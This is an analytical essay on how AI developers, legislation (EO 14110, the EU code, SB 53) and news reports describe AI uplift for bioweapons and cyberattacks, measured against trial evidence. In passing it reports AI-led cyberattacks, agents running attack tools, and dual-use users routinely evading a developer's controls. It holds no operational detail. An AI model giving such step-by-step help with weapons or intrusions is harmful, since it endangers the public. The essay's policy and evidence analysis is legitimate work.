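In July 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that biological misuse involved a chain of steps, some of which required knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether models could supply the harder steps, and found that models could fill in some of them, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei warned of a substantial risk that within two to three years models without safeguards would "fill in all the missing pieces".

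The finding is carefully limited to partial help. The forecast is looser because it moves from missing knowledge to the technical ability to carry out a large attack, even though a person with all the right information would still have to do the laboratory work. When the forecast period ended in July 2026, no published test could show whether the forecast was right, because the one large laboratory trial had used models from mid-2025. Amodei said much less about cyber misuse. He named cybersecurity among the domains where people could misuse models on a grand scale and wanted it to have priority in testing, but he presented research findings only for biology.

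Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) summarised him as saying that AI could help unskilled people develop biological weapons, then quoted his remark about steps. The summary did not mention that he was mostly talking about future models.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) comes closer to describing one ability. OpenAI expected its next models to reach its High level and warned that they might help people with minimal expertise recreate biological threats, or help highly skilled people create weapons. OpenAI covers the physical part of the chain in one sentence, conceding that access to laboratories and materials "remains a barrier" but adding that such barriers "are not absolute". Later, it acknowledges that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions about the bioweaponization pathways".

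Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) and Nolan's *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development* (2025) both reported the warning accurately. But a hurried reader could easily think that bioweapons were imminent, rather than OpenAI's risk label for its next models.

An OpenAI representative told Axios that the company needed "near perfection" in catching harmful use. That standard would be right if a single missed request could cause a disaster, but an attacker who needs many separate answers is easier to stop.

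Amodei returned to the chain in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he worried that a model could walk an average person through designing, making and releasing a weapon. He compared this to technical support for someone who can't fix a computer, except that it would last weeks or months. The comparison describes a compound task well because it includes errors along the way and the need to recover from them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

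The essay's numbers are harder to interpret. Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas, but he did not explain there how Anthropic had measured this. The nearest published figure is the 2.53-fold gain in Anthropic's planning trial, which compared scores for written plans rather than people's chances of making anything. A month after the essay, Active Site reported a 1.32-fold gain for novices on the core laboratory tasks, with an upper limit of 2.35. For novices doing that work, the result is compatible with a doubling but not a tripling.

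He gave cyberattacks only "a brief mention", although AI-led cyberattacks had already happened and AI-led biological attacks had not. His reasons were that cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and that defenders have a better chance of keeping up. Both reasons concern severity, so a reader who judged likelihood by the space he gave each threat would wrongly conclude that biological attacks were more likely.

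### How laws describe the two threats

Legal definitions have to be more exact. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) named both threats when it defined the models it covered. The Congressional Research Service notes that a later order rescinded it on 20 January 2025. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to the most capable general-purpose models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text.

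| Text | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Makes it substantially easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" them | Enables powerful operations by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many kinds of target |
| EU code | Significantly lowers barriers, or raises the possible impact, across six stages from design to use | Significantly lowers barriers, or raises the possible impact, for instance by automating the search for weaknesses or scaling up attacks |
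| SB 53 | Gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one | Carries out an attack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |

An attacker needs every stage of a biological effort, but the American order listed the stages with "or" between them. A model that made only the design much easier would seem to qualify, even if its users could not produce anything. The wording made sense as an early warning, since a government may want to know about a model before it helps with every stage. But if a politician said that a covered model "can help make a bioweapon", most listeners would assume it could do much more than the order required.

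The EU code is the most consistent in treating both threats as chains of stages. It applies the same two tests to both and lists several stages for each. It defines risk modelling as specifying the pathways through which a harm could happen, and it counts the number, capacity and motivation of malicious people among the sources of risk.

SB 53's biological clause covers a person who gets help from a model, while its cyber clause covers a model that acts by itself. Both apply to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 would probably fall outside the cyber clause however much damage it did, because people made a handful of important decisions. The Hugging Face breach is closer to what that clause describes.

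"Expert-level assistance" describes the advice, not what the recipient can do with it. The law partly makes up for this by requiring that the model "materially contribute" to the harm. It also excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form. That exclusion is easy to apply to a single fact, but harder to apply to a model that collects scattered facts and explains why a procedure failed, because each fact may be public even though nobody has published the combination.

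The US government stopped pairing bioweapons with malware in 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models" under a voluntary scheme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that decision depends on classified tests of a model's cyber abilities. Defense One (2026) traces the government's change of approach to Anthropic's Mythos, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

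Company leaders had put biology first for years, but the government wrote a rule around cyber, the threat it had seen demonstrated. Brianna Rosen of IAPS, an AI policy institute, called this focus understandable but wanted the decision to account for other dual-use abilities. Waiting for a similar demonstration in biology would be a poor plan, because the first convincing one might be an attack.

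### What the news reports kept

A long 2026 article in Hindustan Times put the high test scores and the laboratory trial side by side, which gave readers a fair chance to see that the test and the trial measure different things. It also quoted Ouagrham-Gormley on a paradox of uplift, which is that a person who needs a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. But some details could mislead readers. For example, the article reported that novices with models outscored experts on the virology test, but didn't mention that the novices had far more time.

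It also reported that models gave "no significant uplift" in the laboratory. To a statistician this means that chance could explain the difference, but most other readers would think the difference was small, which the trial had too few completions to show.

Anthropic released Mythos only to a limited group because of its cyber abilities. The article suggests that if a new model showed a big jump in dangerous biological skill, its developer might similarly keep it "under lock and key" until someone had measured the uplift. But Mythos's skills showed up within days on test networks, while a laboratory trial takes months and, so far, has lagged several models behind.

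Headline writers had less reason to exaggerate what models could do in cyber, because models had completed whole operations, but they were more likely to leave out the conditions under which the models succeeded. The Jakarta Post correctly wrote that OpenAI's models had cracked the "hardest" British test, but its headline did not mention that nobody was defending the network. Counting victims was also difficult, as the conflicting figures for the backup-service attack showed. Reporters can correct a victim count later, but there is no similar way to correct the impression that a high biology score means a weapon is close.

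Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models was harder for reporters to cover, because it concerned real users but no known weapon. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* describes five cases in which Anthropic banned working scientists. The company could not "assert that they intended harm". It said the cases were evidence of what the models could do, but they could not show that anyone would use that ability to develop a weapon.

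Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. In one of the five cases, a user wanted help with a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily. A grant application is a very early step, and such research can also serve vaccine development, but a funded laboratory with trained staff could probably do more with a model's help than a novice could.

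CBS and Scripps kept the word "possible" in their headlines. Leong (2026) left it out of the headline *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, but explains in the article that users rarely ask a model outright for a weapon and that the concern is incremental, specialised help. The Indian Express headline, *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, could suggest that the biologists were Chinese or Russian, but the article connects those countries to cases about conventional weapons, and Anthropic didn't name the biologists' countries.

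As quoted in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), Anthropic considered the cases evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" but of dual-use research, linked to worrying states, that routinely evades the company's controls.

They also cite an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists. Of these, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The survey measured professional opinion, not public concern. Because the question combines the present with the near future, the result doesn't show how many of the specialists think the risk has already risen.

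### Short versions against the evidence

No published evidence supports the claim that "a model can make a bioweapon", the shortest version of the biology example. In Anthropic's 2026 trial, even biologists with a model's help produced no fully workable plan. Hindustan Times reports that one evaluator told Anthropic that Mythos had suggested steps "which would actually guarantee failure". The equivalent claim about cyber, that a model can carry out an attack, is now true for some targets. An accurate claim about biology has to specify who used the model, for what task and with what result, as in "novices with a model were somewhat more likely to keep cells alive".

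Help with one step can raise the chance of completing the whole task and still not matter much. Suppose a beginner has a one in a thousand chance of completing all the stages. If a model doubles the chance of success at one stage, the overall chance also doubles, to two in a thousand. A headline that AI doubles the chance of making a bioweapon would be correct but would badly mislead most readers. For a professional laboratory whose chance rose from 40% to 80%, the same headline would understate the change. Reports should therefore give the success rates with and without the model and specify whose they are.

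Public statements also tend to treat novices and experts as if they benefited equally from AI models. Amodei's worry about a model that makes everyone "a PhD virologist" is about knowledge, but a real virologist also has years of practice. Anthropic's statements about Claude Opus 4 show the confusion this can cause. In May 2025, the company added strict protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would give dangerous help. Amodei later wrote that models of that period might have doubled or tripled the chance of success. The Indian Express reported that in September 2026 the company said Opus 4 had not been capable enough to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research.

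These three statements can all be true, because a skilled user needs help with harder problems than a beginner does, and taking a precaution doesn't mean the risk has been established. But someone who read them as three answers to the same question would reasonably conclude that Anthropic had changed its mind.

The last simplification is to treat the biological and cyber cases as having the same structure. A Scripps News article mostly about biology quotes a line from Anthropic's September report, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", although the passage is about cybersecurity. Applying the claim to biology could mislead readers, because an unskilled cyber attacker can have an agent run the tools, as with ARTEX, but nobody has shown that an unskilled person can get a comparable substitute for laboratory work.

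### Whether the warnings exaggerate

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that warnings such as Amodei's "rest on limited evidence and theoretical problems". David Manheim, who founded a research association on long-term survival, told the magazine that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. The United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet its deadliest modern bioweapon attack remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University concludes that having the skills doesn't necessarily make people want to use such a weapon.

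This is strong evidence against the idea that attacks soon follow once people are able to carry them out. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's worry, which is about people who don't yet have that ability. He argues that those who finish a doctorate are usually disciplined and have a lot to lose, so long training keeps the ability away from most people who would want to use it. If a model replaced the training, it would remove this barrier. The argument is plausible, but it depends on whether a model can replace the training.

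Amodei also writes that sceptics first said everything was already on Google, then "retreated" to the objection that models were not useful from end to end. But the later objection is the better one, and the laboratory trial has so far supported it for novices. Amodei thinks the best objection, which he rarely hears, is that people who want to kill at random may lack the patience for a process that takes months. He accepts that this may protect us but considers it too flimsy to rely on.

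Some critics suspect that the warnings serve the companies that issue them, because a product that might help build a weapon sounds very powerful and strict rules could burden smaller rivals. The Miami Herald points out that OpenAI, which launched a biodefence programme in May 2026, had itself warned of the danger. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI told founders that safety and security services would "pencil out for investors", meaning make money.

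There is also evidence against this suspicion. OpenAI's programme is free for vetted researchers and government agencies. Amodei writes that the classifiers that block biological misuse account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. In 2023 he told senators that rigorous testing might have to slow AI development substantially. The heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These facts make a purely commercial motive less likely, but a company can believe its warnings and still profit from them. It therefore helps that some of the evidence for the warnings comes from outside the companies, such as from the British government's tests.

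Another complaint is that dramatic future dangers draw attention away from present harms. In his testimony, Amodei called privacy, bias and misinformation "certainly important" but told the senators he most wanted to draw their attention to the risks two to three years away. The Reuters headline shows that biology got the attention. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, lists the four risks the EU code requires developers to assess every time: CBRN threats, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Privacy and discrimination are not on that list, though developers must also look for other risks to fundamental rights.

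CBS News's coverage of Anthropic's September report is a clearer example. It led with the five biological cases, in which nobody could show that the scientists intended harm. Lower down, it reported a harm that was already happening: Chinese security services had used Claude to profile activists living abroad. An editor can defend this order because a biological attack could kill far more people. The complaint that possible harms get more attention than current ones applies much less to cyberattacks, since AI-assisted intrusions already have victims.

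Other critics worry instead that people will find null results too reassuring. Joe Torres, who co-wrote the paper on the laboratory trial, thinks the trial should temper concerns about people without a scientific background. His co-author Righetti told Hindustan Times that nobody should dismiss the fact that some novices did produce a virus. Their success is surprising, but some of them had used only the internet, so it suggests that the work is easier than many people believed, whether or not models help. Better reasons for caution are the small number of people who finished and the lack of any such trial with experts or newer models.

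### Warning before proof

OpenAI defends early warnings by saying it is not acceptable "to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs". Safeguards and laws take time to prepare, so a warning issued only after there is proof may come too late. Proof may also be impossible to obtain legitimately. Hindustan Times reports that making parts of a weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. A Microsoft team that studied weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders kept its work on computers because of a warning that making the sequences could look like weapons development.

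The case for early warning is strong, but it doesn't justify every warning. A company that keeps forecasting danger two years ahead can never be proved wrong unless it also says what result would change its mind. People may also stop listening after several warnings without an attack, even if the risk has grown. Amodei proposes a reasonable compromise for legislation that would require transparency first and add stricter, more targeted rules as evidence of danger accumulates. In January 2026, he thought it might soon be time for such rules on bioweapons.

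Transparency is difficult when the details are dangerous. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei described Anthropic's findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. He added that officials who had seen more found the results disquieting. OpenAI held back details that could help people get around its safeguards. According to Leong, Anthropic shared its findings with governments and other developers but kept the scientists' names secret because exposure could harm legitimate research. Each decision was sensible, but together they mean that the public can't check the conclusions, and a company could use the same secrecy to hide either a weak case for alarm or a strong one.

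SB 53 deals with part of this problem. Developers may redact their safety documents to protect the public, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as safety allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. In principle this covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, although a vague statement is hard to prove false.

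Developers could also publish much more about their studies without helping anyone build a weapon. They could report how many people took part, what training they had, which stage they worked on, what they could use without the model, and how many in each group succeeded. Active Site published all of these details for its trial, so outsiders could argue about what the result meant.
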